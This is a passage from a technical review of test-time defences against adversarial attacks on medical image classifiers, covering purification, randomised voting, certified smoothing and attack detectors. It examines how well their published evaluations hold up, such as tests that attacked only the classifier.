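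The attack was also fairly mild. It took few steps and, according to the formula in the paper, used gradients from the classifier alone. Karami and colleagues leave adaptive attacks, which also account for the purifier, to future work. DiffPure scored 89.6% on CIFAR-10 against an attack on the classifier alone, and less than half of that once the attacker included the purifier. MedFedPure's 87.33% may drop as much under an adaptive attack, but brain scans differ too much from CIFAR-10 images to predict its score from DiffPure's.

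### Where the purifier's training images come from

A purifier fills in hidden detail based on its training images, so those images should resemble the ones it will clean. Every experiment above met this condition. Nie and colleagues downloaded pretrained diffusion models, each trained on the same dataset that supplied the test images. Lee and Kim trained a separate model for the house-number images. Karami and colleagues trained their detector and purifier on clean images from the dataset they tested. None of these experiments shows how a purifier performs on scans from a different hospital than the one that supplied its training images.

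A hospital that wants a well-matched purifier needs many of its own patients' scans, but not their diagnoses. This is an advantage over adversarial training, but it does little to ease the limits set by data-protection law, because training a purifier on patients' scans is still processing health data. A hospital with a lawful basis for that could probably use the same scans to retrain a classifier if it had the weights. In MedFedPure, for example, hospitals train the classifier without sharing scans, but the published procedure trains the detector and purifier on the whole dataset. The paper does not explain how separate hospitals would do this without pooling their images.

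Diffusion models can also reproduce their training images. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, recovered more than a thousand training images by generating many samples and looking for near-copies. Dar and colleagues later found memorised patient images in diffusion models trained on CT, MRI and X-ray collections. This leak is more serious than membership inference because it reveals the scan itself.

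How much it matters that a purifier memorises training scans depends on who has access to it. An outsider who sends scans to a hospital and receives diagnoses can't ask the purifier to generate images. A vendor loses that protection if it ships the purifier to customers or publishes it. Memorisation could also undermine a promise to delete data. If a vendor deletes the scans when its licence ends but keeps a purifier that can reproduce some of them, it arguably still has copies.

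The developer can reduce the risk by removing duplicate images, because models memorise repeated images more readily. Differential privacy would help too, but its noise might blur the rare details that the purifier needs to preserve. The developer could also train the purifier only on the noise levels it will use. DiffPure at $t^* = 0.1$ never starts from pure noise, so its network never has to generate an image from nothing. Such a purifier should be harder to extract images from, though I know of no experiment that has tested this.

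Training a purifier on public images avoids most of these problems and may well be enough for common examinations. The transfer results of Dong and colleagues suggest that robustness learned from one public collection of chest X-rays can carry over to others. Public images are less likely to be enough for rare diseases or unusual scanners, because a purifier may not preserve findings that were absent from its training data. A hospital can test a public purifier without training anything, by running a few hundred of its own clean scans with known diagnoses through it and counting how many diagnoses change, with particular attention to small lesions. This needs far less data than training, and in the United States HIPAA would probably allow it as quality assessment.

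### Corrections computed for each input

Some recent defences need no generative model because they get their correction from the base model. They mostly protect vision-language models such as CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. CLIP converts an image and a set of captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, then labels the image with the caption whose embedding is most similar to the image's. Hospitals could use such a model to look for a disease by describing it in words.

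Xing, Zhao and Sebe proposed the test-time counterattack (TTC) in 2025. It attacks the input a second time, on the defender's behalf. If $F(x)$ is the embedding of the received image, the defender looks for a small change $\delta$ that moves the embedding as far as possible from where it is:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \varepsilon_c} \|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|_2$$

The defender doesn't need to know the image's correct class. If the attacker has pushed the image into a small, unnatural region of the embedding space, moving it away from that region may be enough to return it to that class. But the same calculation acts as an attack on a clean image. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) applied the counterattack to every image in eight datasets, and clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 21.3%.

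TTC therefore needs a test that decides which images to correct. The original version adds weak random noise and measures how far the embedding moves. Attacked images move slightly less than clean ones, but the difference is small, and the test wrongly picks out many clean images. Malik and colleagues found that the pattern reverses under stronger noise. They measure the drift

$$\tau(x) = \|F(x) - F(T(x))\|_2$$

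where $T(x)$ is the image with random noise of up to 24/255 added to each value. Attacked images now move much further than clean ones. Their system, called drift gating, applies the counterattack only when $\tau(x)$ is above 0.85. The table gives averages over the eight datasets.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.01% |
| Counterattack on every image | 21.3% | 70.9% |
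| Counterattack chosen by weak noise | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| Counterattack chosen by strong noise | 73.2% | 69.6% |

Drift gating left about 90% of clean images untouched and recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Compared with the original test, it improved clean accuracy but hardly changed accuracy under attack.

That recovery rate applies only to a fixed attack. Malik and colleagues ran PGD for 100 steps at 4/255 against CLIP alone, before adding any defence. They argue that this is realistic because attackers often have the public model but don't know what protects it. The defence also worked against other attack methods and at 8/255. But adding strong random noise to every image, without the counterattack, brought accuracy under attack to 60.5%. Since random noise disrupts these perturbations so easily, recovering from them is little evidence that the defence would work against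 perturbations designed to survive it.

An attacker who knew about the gate could look for an image that fools CLIP while keeping its drift below 0.85. Malik and colleagues did not test this, but they found that clean and attacked images drift by similar amounts in two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, so the gate doesn't work on those models. The difference in drift therefore depends on the model and the attack, and an attacker might be able to remove it. Earlier corrections of this kind have a poor record. SODEF steers the network's internal signals towards stable values, and Lee and Kim measured a classifier's accuracy at 49.3% with SODEF and 53.7% without it.

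The counterattack requires gradients through CLIP's image encoder, so a hospital with a sealed product can't use it. Malik and colleagues also improved a related method, AOM, that requires only the embeddings. AOM averages the embeddings of ten noisy copies of the image and moves the original embedding towards or past that average. With drift gating, it reached 72.9% on clean images and 72.6% under the same fixed attack.

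Neither method trains on patient data, so neither has a purifier that could memorise a scan. Someone still has to choose the drift threshold, however. Malik and colleagues chose it by comparing accuracy on labelled clean and attacked images from the same eight datasets they used for their main results. The threshold also worked on ImageNet and four variants of it, so it is less likely to have been merely fitted to those eight datasets. But the images showed things like pets, flowers, aircraft and satellite views. Scans of the same organ look far more alike, and a threshold that separates clean from attacked photographs may not work on them. A hospital would have to set the threshold again on its own labelled scans, though it would need many fewer than for retraining.

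## Adding randomness and taking a vote

DiffPure's resistance to attack comes partly from randomness, and other defences rely mainly on it. These defences alter the image at random before the model processes it, so the attacker can't know the model's exact input. Many alter several copies of the image and combine the model's predictions by a vote or an average. Most need no training data, so they suit a hospital that can't use its patients' scans for training.

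### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed one of the simplest randomised defences in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. It resizes a 299-pixel-square photograph to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel-square frame and fills the rest with zeros. The number of possible positions ranges from 33 × 33 for a 299-pixel image to 2 × 2 for a 330-pixel one, which gives 12,528 patterns across all sizes. The classifier runs only once, on one randomly chosen pattern, so the defence adds almost no time.

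They tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all of their networks classified correctly. The table shows the results for one network, Inception-v3, with attacks computed on the network alone.

| Attack | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.3% |
| FGSM, 2 brightness levels | 33.2% | 65.1% |
| FGSM, 10 brightness levels | 33.0% | 52.4% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% |
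| C&W | 0% | 96.9% |

DeepFool and C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner) are iterative attacks that search for a very small perturbation that fools the network. Both succeeded every time against the undefended network, but random resizing undid nearly all of the damage. FGSM, a cruder attack, fooled fewer images without the defence but far more than the other two with it. Xie and colleagues explain that an iterative attack fits its perturbation closely to one network, so a small change to the input can break it. The attacks that succeed most often against the base model can therefore be the least effective against the defended system.

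An entry using the defence also came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, with a score of 0.924. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the entry combined the defence with an adversarially trained model. That model alone scored 0.773 and would have ranked 56th. Randomness therefore helped a good deal, but the result doesn't show what it would do for a model without adversarial training.

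Xie and colleagues did not test an attack on all 12,528 patterns because they considered it computationally impossible. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that Athalye and colleagues disputed this argument. The attacker only needs a perturbation that works on most of the patterns, and can look for it by averaging the gradient over a random sample of patterns at each step.

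Random resizing has had mixed results on medical images. In the thyroid study, a version that averaged five copies left the clean Dice score unchanged. When *MedRDF* tested the original method on chest X-rays with a ResNet-18 classifier, clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 66.2%. The paper attributes this to resizing, which can destroy lesions a few pixels wide. But when it took a vote over many resized copies, clean accuracy was 90.8%. Resizing alone therefore can't explain the loss, which may have come from the padding or from relying on a single copy.

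### How MedRDF works

MedRDF, by Mengting Xu, Tao Zhang and Daoqiang Zhang, handles each image in four steps:

1. Make 10,000 copies of the image and add fresh random noise to each.
2. Pass each copy through a simple filter to remove most of the noise.
3. Run the unchanged classifier on every copy and count the answers.
4. Return the most common answer, or abstain if its lead over the second is too small.

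The main version uses salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. A noise level of 0.1 normally changes a tenth of the pixels. A median filter handles this noise well because a 3×3 neighbourhood contains about one altered pixel on average, and that pixel rarely supplies the median value. The filtered copies still differ slightly, depending on which pixels the noise replaced.

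Voting should help because an adversarial example often sits in a small pocket of images that the classifier gets wrong, surrounded by images it gets right. Random changes move most of the copies out of the pocket. The method needs no training and uses only the classifier's output labels, so a hospital could apply it to a sealed product. As with a filter, the hospital would still need some labelled scans to choose the strength of the random changes.

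Xu and colleagues tested MedRDF on 3,886 public chest X-rays showing COVID-19, viral pneumonia or neither, with about a tenth of the images set aside for testing. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 classifier under 100-step PGD at 8/255.

| System | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Median filter, no noise or vote | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Noise and vote, no filter | 89.8% | 82.2% |
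| Noise, median filter and vote | 91.6% | 91.2% |

The full system recovered more than 98% of the lost accuracy, and accuracy on clean images fell by only one point. With two other classifiers, clean accuracy fell by 3 and 6 points, and accuracy under attack was about 89%. Most of the gain came from the noise, since the filter alone did not improve accuracy.

With the smaller ResNet-18 classifier, the vote over 10,000 copies took 3.8 seconds per X-ray. Using 100 copies cut the time to 0.1 seconds and lowered accuracy under seven-step PGD from 93.2% to 92.2%.

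### Which model the attacker targeted

Xu and colleagues call PGD a white-box attack, but the attacker seems to have had access only to the classifier, not to the noise, filter and vote around it. The paper defines the problem as correcting examples that are adversarial for the pretrained model, and describes the attack in its test of noise levels as PGD on ResNet-50. That test supports this reading:

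| Perturbation budget | Noise level 0.05 | Noise level 0.1 | Noise level 0.15 | Noise level 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 93.4% | 91.6% | 77.4% | 50.0% |
| 2/255 | 93.0% | 91.8% | 79.4% | 51.6% |
| 4/255 | 92.4% | 91.8% | 82.0% | 54.0% |
| 8/255 | 91.1% | 91.2% | 84.8% | 59.6% |
| 16/255 | 87.8% | 91.4% | 89.4% | 73.0% |

At a noise level of 0.2, accuracy rises from 50.0% on clean images to 73.0% under the strongest attack. Worst-case accuracy can't rise with the attack budget, so the true figure in the bottom right corner is at most 50.0%. At 0.1, the level Xu and colleagues chose, accuracy barely changes as the budget grows eightfold, which suggests the attack had little effect on the defended system at any strength.

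The results on skin lesions show the same problem. With ResNet-50, MedRDF correctly classified 68.7% of clean images but 78.5% of images attacked with seven-step PGD, possibly because the attacker uses the correct diagnosis to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about the diagnosis. A system that responds to the perturbation differently from the base model could use that information to classify the image correctly.

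MedRDF was also tested against two attacks that need only queries, with even stranger results. On chest X-rays, a version with Gaussian noise and no filter had an accuracy of 28.8% on clean images and 64.6% under RayS, one of the two attacks. If both figures come from the same images, RayS more than doubled accuracy. The paper doesn't specify whether the attacks queried the classifier or the whole system, but an attack on the whole system should not have raised its accuracy.

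The skin-lesion accuracies are also hard to interpret because about 67% of the images in that collection show ordinary moles. A model that always answers "mole" would therefore score about 67%, and MedRDF with ResNet-50 scored 66.4% under 100-step PGD. The images were only 28 pixels square, so they are a poor test of whether a defence preserves small lesions.

### The comparison with adversarial training

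Xu and colleagues report that MedRDF did better than three forms of adversarial training. These are the chest X-ray results with ResNet-50:

| Method | Clean images | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 90.8% | 65.0% | 61.4% | 4.17 hours |
| TRADES | 87.8% | 72.4% | 71.6% | 5.57 hours |
| MART | 89.2% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 4.57 hours |
| MedRDF | 91.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% | 0.66 hours |

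TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training that change the loss. The paper doesn't state which model the attacker used to compute the examples for the retrained networks, but the attacker appears to have targeted them directly, since standard adversarial training lost 29 points and more PGD steps did more damage. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network lost only about one point when the attack came from an ordinary copy, but more than 40 when the attack targeted the network itself. If the attacker did target the retrained networks directly, the table compares them under that attack with MedRDF under an attack on only one of its parts. The table doesn't show that voting is safer than retraining.

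The comparison's results for other networks also combine different versions of MedRDF. For ResNet-18, it lists 95.6% accuracy on clean images and 89.6% under 100-step PGD, but no single version achieved both. In the detailed results, the version that removes the noise by blurring scored 95.6% on clean images and 54.0% under the attack, while the version with a median filter scored 91.2% and 89.6%.

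The training times also weaken the case against retraining. Standard adversarial training took about four hours on this small dataset, a modest amount of time for someone who has the weights and the right to use the data.

### Abstentions and the Robust Metric

MedRDF's formal guarantee covers chance variation in the vote, not robustness to an attacker. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the votes for the two most common answers. MedRDF abstains unless the probability that a fair coin would split $n_A + n_B$ votes at least this unevenly is at most 0.001. With 100 copies and two possible answers, the winner needs at least 67 votes. With 10,000 copies it needs only about 5,165, because chance has less effect on the vote shares when there are more votes.

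According to the paper's Proposition 1, MedRDF will rarely return an answer other than the one that would win with infinitely many noisy copies of the same image. The proposition includes neither an adversarial perturbation nor a limit on its size. If an attacker alters the image so that 60% of its noisy copies receive the wrong diagnosis, the test will confirm that diagnosis with high confidence.

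The Robust Metric is meant to help a doctor decide whether to accept an answer. For $K$ possible diagnoses and $n$ copies, it is

$$\text{RM} = \frac{K\,(n_A - n_B)}{n}$$

With three diagnoses, a value of 1 means that the winner leads the runner-up by a third of all the votes, so it has at least 5/9 of them. Xu and colleagues treat lower values as a reason for a doctor to look again. With ResNet-50, MedRDF misclassified 8.6% of the X-rays, both when they were clean and when they were attacked with 100-step PGD. This rule flagged 7.8% of the clean images (7.2% misclassified and 0.6% correct) and 9.0% of the attacked images (7.8% misclassified and 1.2% correct).

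That is useful for finding doubtful diagnoses but not for detecting attacks, since it flagged clean and attacked images at nearly the same rate.

### Randomised smoothing and the certified radius

A vote over noisy copies can yield a guarantee against every attack within a budget, provided that the noise has the right form. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result. For a classifier $f$, they define a smoothed classifier $g$ that returns the most probable answer under Gaussian noise:

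$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each value in the image receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and $f$ classifies a share $p_A > 1/2$ of the noisy copies of $x$ as A. An attacker changes the image by $\delta$. The proof is based on the worst case, which is the classifier whose share of A answers would fall the most after this change, among all those that start with the share $p_A$.

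The noisy copies of $x$ and of $x + \delta$ come from two overlapping clouds. For any noisy image $u$, the density in the second cloud divided by the density in the first is

$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta \cdot (u - x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This ratio depends only on how far $u$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier answers A where the ratio is lowest, because those images become rarest after the move. Its boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to $\delta$. The boundary must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$ for a share $p_A$ of the first cloud to fall on A's side. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

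The attack brings the image closer to this boundary by $\|\delta\|_2$, so the share of copies that still receive A is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This share stays above one half, and A keeps its majority, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

$R$ is the certified radius. The result holds for any model, because every other classifier with the same $p_A$ does at least as well as the worst one. With more than two classes, Cohen and colleagues also use the share of the second most common answer. The formula above remains valid in that case but can understate the radius. They proved that nobody can certify a larger radius than theirs from the vote shares alone.

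If $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.95$, the radius is $0.25 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.95) = 0.25 \times 1.645 \approx 0.41$. After an attack of length 0.2, at least 80% of the copies would still be classified as A.

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. If the network classifies 9,500 of 10,000 copies as A, the true share is at least about 0.943 with 99.9% confidence, which lowers the certified radius to about 0.40. Even if it classifies all 10,000 as A, the certified radius is only about 0.80 at this noise level. The number of copies matters more here than in MedRDF because a larger sample allows a larger certified radius.

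The certificate is useful even though the hospital never sees the original image. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.41 and the attacker changed it by less than that, the original would have received the same answer. But the certificate covers only the stability of the answer, so an image in which the model missed a tumour can also have a large certified radius.

This theorem doesn't apply to MedRDF's preferred version, because salt-and-pepper noise isn't Gaussian. It could apply to the Gaussian version, with $f$ as the filter and classifier combined. Xu and colleagues report no radii, but if the Gaussian version's noise level of 0.1 is the standard deviation, 95% of the votes would give a radius of 0.16.

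### How small the radius is

A radius of 0.41 is small next to the usual ℓ∞ budget. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. An attacker who changes all of them by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 distance of

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2$$

This is about 30 times the certified radius. The certificate would cover a change of 8 levels in only about 170 of the values, or a change of roughly a quarter of one level in all of them. To certify 12.2 with the same share of votes, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of 7.4, more than seven times the brightness range, which would make any image unrecognisable.

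A smoothed classifier may resist changes much larger than its certified radius, because the radius is calculated for the worst classifier that fits the votes.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a radius above a chosen size. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet, with the best noise level for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise level σ |
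|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Larger radii require more noise, which reduces accuracy on clean images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 amounts to about 64 brightness levels. The smaller lesion in the DiffPure example, 2 pixels square and 30 levels brighter than its surroundings, would be fainter than this noise. Averaging thousands of noisy copies before classification would reveal the lesion again, but smoothing classifies each copy separately. If the classifier tends to label the noisy copies "healthy", adding more copies will not change the majority vote.

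Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise, because a shape that spans more pixels is easier to pick out. This helps with large organs and masses, but it helps with small lesions only if the scan itself records them at a finer resolution, because enlarging an image adds no information.

### Certifying a classifier without changing it

Randomised smoothing works well only if the classifier stays accurate on noisy images. In MedRDF, one classifier's accuracy on chest X-rays fell from 93.4% to 28.2% when noise was added to the images without a filter, and the vote was also 28.2% accurate. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by training the classifier on noisy images, which a hospital with a finished product can't do.

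Denoised smoothing instead takes the vote over $f(D(x+\eta))$, where $D$ is a denoiser placed in front of the classifier. The theorem makes no assumptions about the function, so the certificate remains valid for the denoiser and classifier together, although a poor denoiser can make the radius small or the answer wrong.

Salman and colleagues came close to the certified accuracy of Cohen and colleagues when they could compute gradients through the classifier, but not when they had to treat it as a black box. They also certified commercial image-recognition services that they could reach only through an API. A hospital with a sealed product is in the same position, although thousands of queries for each image could be expensive.

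Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the need to train a denoiser by using an existing diffusion model. They match the diffusion model's noise schedule to the noise in the vote. Such models usually represent brightness from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so $\sigma = 0.25$ becomes 0.5. In the notation used for DiffPure, the matching step is the one where

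$$\frac{1 - \alpha(t^*)}{\alpha(t^*)} = 0.5^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha(t^*) = 0.8$$

The defender scales the noisy image by $\sqrt{0.8}$ and has the diffusion model predict the clean image in a single step. Running DiffPure's hundred or so steps on thousands of copies would be far too slow. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* adds that errors accumulate over many steps, so the result can be far from the clean image.

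Carlini and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 without changing the classifier or the diffusion model. The best earlier method of any kind had reached 57%, and denoised smoothing with a purpose-built denoiser had reached 41%. Some of the improvement may come from a more accurate classifier rather than the denoiser.

Most later work tries to fix errors that the denoiser introduces. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) finds that denoisers often "hallucinate", producing an image that no longer shows its original class. It uses the classifier's confidence to recognise such images and fine-tunes the classifier on the others. The paper claims the highest certified accuracy of any denoised-smoothing method at every radius it tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so a hospital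 that must leave the classifier alone can't use this improvement, and 71% remains the more relevant figure for it.

If a denoiser replaces a faint lesion with healthy tissue on most copies, as a purifier might, the vote will certify the scan as healthy. A hospital would therefore need a denoiser that suits its scans, which brings back the data problems of purification. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) tries to avoid the need for data by using a text-to-image model as the denoiser and adapting it with a few synthetic images. It reports better certified robustness for CLIP than earlier methods achieved with the full training data. It is doubtful that this would work on scans, because a general text-to-image model may have learned little about what distinguishes a diseased organ from a healthy one.

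### Giving some votes more weight

A simple vote counts every copy of the image equally, even if a random change has made one of them useless. SAFER, the system introduced in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026), instead weights copies by how closely they agree with the rest. It uses the original image and four altered copies, each of which includes a blur or another filter that removes fine detail. It compares the features that the network computes from each copy, discards the copy that agrees least with the others, and takes a weighted average of the remaining predictions.

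The reasoning is that every altered version weakens the perturbation, so the original should stand out because it carries the most. The test used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with adversarial examples made on a substitute model at a perturbation size of 8/255. SAFER is wrapped around Tent, a method that also updates the model.

| Method | Clean images | Attacked images |
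|---|---|---|
| Tent alone | 85.4% | 27.8% |
| JPEG compression | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Equal weights | 84.3% | 76.8% |
| Weighted by agreement | 84.5% | 78.4% |
| Weighted, worst version discarded | 84.6% | 79.8% |

The weighting improved on a simple average by only three points. JPEG compression alone provided most of the gain, which suggests that these stored perturbations were easy to disrupt.

A hospital could not use this method as it stands because Tent changes the model's weights. A version that averaged the altered images without updating the model finished at about 47% accuracy on a stream of attacked paintings, compared with about 75% for Tent with SAFER. The weights also come from statistics over a batch of 64 images, so the system can't compute them for a single scan.

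Koziak and Guo also tested an attacker who knows about the random alterations. On paintings, SAFER's accuracy was 73.1% against the stored examples, but it fell to between 6% and 7% when the attacker averaged gradients over eight fresh sets of alterations at each step. Accuracy was about as low with equal vote weights as with unequal ones, so the weakness lies in the random alterations and not in how SAFER counts the votes.

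### Averaging inside the network

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, average the network's internal features instead of its answers. Stochastic resonance is a technique from signal processing that adds small disturbances to a coarse measurement and averages the results to recover finer detail. Here the disturbances are shifts of the image by a few pixels. For shifts of up to $d$ pixels in each direction, the defence computes

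$$\hat\varphi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\big(\varphi(g_i(x))\big), \qquad N = (2d+1)^2$$

where $g_i$ shifts the image, $\varphi$ is the first part of the network, and $A_i$ shifts the features back so that they line up. The rest of the network then runs once on the average. With $d = 3$ there are 49 shifted copies. Because the features line up again, the method also suits tasks that require an answer for every pixel, where a vote over shifted images would blur the boundaries.

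The argument for the defence is that the features of the true image agree across the shifts while the effects of the perturbation do not. If those effects were uncorrelated, averaging 49 of them would reduce their typical size to 1/√49, or a seventh. Lao and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.09 and 0.41 in different layers of one network, under an attack that took the shifts into account. If the effects have equal size and correlation $\rho$, the average shrinks them by a factor of

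$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

With 49 copies and the measured correlations, between 33% and 65% of the original effect remains. The defence should therefore weaken such an attack, but by much less than a factor of seven.

Lao and colleagues tested six tasks: classification, estimating depth from two cameras, estimating depth from one, tracking motion between video frames, labelling every pixel in street scenes, and matching images with captions. None of the datasets was medical. On ImageNet, the defence recovered 55.8% of the accuracy that a small vision transformer lost to PGD at 4/255, and clean accuracy rose slightly. With a ResNet-50 at the same perturbation limit, it raised accuracy only from 9.5% to 22.0%.

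The largest figure for depth from two cameras, a 71.9% reduction in error, is a share of the total error under attack rather than of the error that the attack added, so it isn't a recovery rate. In that test, the average error was 64.0 without a defence, 18.0 with stochastic resonance and 11.1 with the paper's version of randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing, the older method, therefore did better there, although stochastic resonance did better at the largest budget.

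Segmenting the street scenes is the task closest to outlining a nodule or an organ. The score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100. Against one attack at 2/255, the defence raised the score from 18.4 to 32.8 and also improved it near boundaries. Against a stronger attack at 8/255, the score rose only from 0.4 to 2.3, which is still too low to be useful.

The most encouraging result comes from a test in which the attacker knew every shift and computed gradients through all of them. Under 100-step PGD, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 46.4% accuracy by itself and 52.4% with stochastic resonance. This is a real gain against a strong attack, but the network had already been retrained. Lao and colleagues give no such accuracy figures for an ordinary network, which is what a hospital that can't retrain would have.

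They also argue that the memory the attack needs protects the defence, because attacking one ImageNet-sized image through all 49 copies took 10.6 gigabytes. A current data-centre processor has several times that much memory, and an attacker could use less by randomly selecting shifts at each step. The defence takes only about 0.16 seconds per image with ResNet-50 on an old graphics processor. It needs no training data, but it needs access to the network's internal features, so a hospital that can only send images and read answers can't use it.

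## Detecting attacked inputs and referring them to a person

Filters, purifiers and votes are all meant to recover the right answer from an attacked image. A detector only flags images that look attacked, so someone else has to diagnose them, which in a hospital would usually be a radiologist. Because the perturbation is nearly invisible, the radiologist can't confirm the attack by looking but can still read the scan as usual.

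MedRDF's abstentions and MedFedPure's reconstruction test can both flag scans, but the value of a flag depends on what the hospital does with it. If software clears scans that nobody else reads, referring a flagged scan to a person can replace the software's wrong answer with that person's reading. If a radiologist reads every scan anyway, the flag is only a warning to ignore the software. A hospital that simply rejected flagged scans would let an attacker delay a patient's diagnosis.

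A detector gives each image a score and flags those above a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of attacked images it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Many papers report only the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

### Comparing predictions before and after a change

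Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, turned simple image filters into a detector. (This is Weilin Xu, not the Mengting Xu who developed MedRDF.) They run the classifier on the image as received and again on filtered copies, then compare the predictions. If $g(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ are the filters, the score is

$$s(x) = \max_j \, \|g(x) - g(q_j(x))\|_1$$

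The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, so the score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a scan a 95% chance of being healthy and the filtered copy a 20% chance. Each probability has moved by 0.75, so the score is 1.5. A clean image should score near 0, because the filter removes little that the classifier relies on.

Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 5% of one group of clean images exceeded it, then tested it on other images. They used up to eleven attacks on each dataset, all made against the classifier alone.

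| Dataset | Successful attacks flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% |

These averages depend heavily on the mix of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged every example from the ℓ2 version of C&W, but only 55% of those from BIM, an iterated form of FGSM that closely resembles PGD. It flagged 21% of successful FGSM examples. Xu and colleagues suspect that the detector misses more BIM and FGSM examples because these attacks make larger perturbations, which their filters undo less well.

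*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) applies the same idea to medical images, using random noise instead of filters. The detector adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to the image eight times and takes the median change in the model's output. It flags the image if this change is more than twice the standard deviation of the changes for clean images. Across three networks and three public collections (children's chest X-rays, retinal photographs and brain MRI), it flagged an average of 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones.

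The attacks in this test were unusually easy to detect. Each iterative attack stopped as soon as the predicted class changed, which leaves the image just across the boundary between the classes, where a little noise can push it back. Xu and colleagues had made high-confidence examples because a detector could easily reject low-confidence ones. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also left out failed attacks and images that the model already misclassified. When they kept both, in a test of one network on 624 chest X-rays, the detection rate was 86.1%, although some of the missed attacks would be harmless because they didn't change the diagnosis. The rate was 98.0% on the 429 X-rays where the model had originally been confident and correct. A hospital could not select scans this way, since it would need the original image and the correct diagnosis.

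The paper claims that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against this detector, but it reports no attempt to do so. An obvious adaptive attack would average gradients over many random noise samples, as Koziak and Guo did to defeat SAFER's random alterations.

### Measuring distance inside the network

Other detectors look at the features that the network computes from an image, on the theory that an adversarial example has unusual ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance. For each class $c$, they average the features of the training images to get a mean $\mu_c$. They also compute a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If $f(x)$ is the list of features for a new image, the squared distance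 to the nearest class is

$$M(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal images vary little. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 5, a deviation of 3 units from the mean adds 9 to $M(x)$ in the first feature and 0.36 in the second.

Lee and colleagues compute such a score at several layers and combine the scores using weights fitted to clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flagged 95.8% of C&W examples, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). Weights fitted only to FGSM examples also worked against other attacks.

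LID examines how an image's nearest neighbours are arranged in feature space. With $r_i$ as the distance to the $i$-th nearest of $n$ neighbours, the estimate is

$$\text{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_n}\right)^{-1}$$

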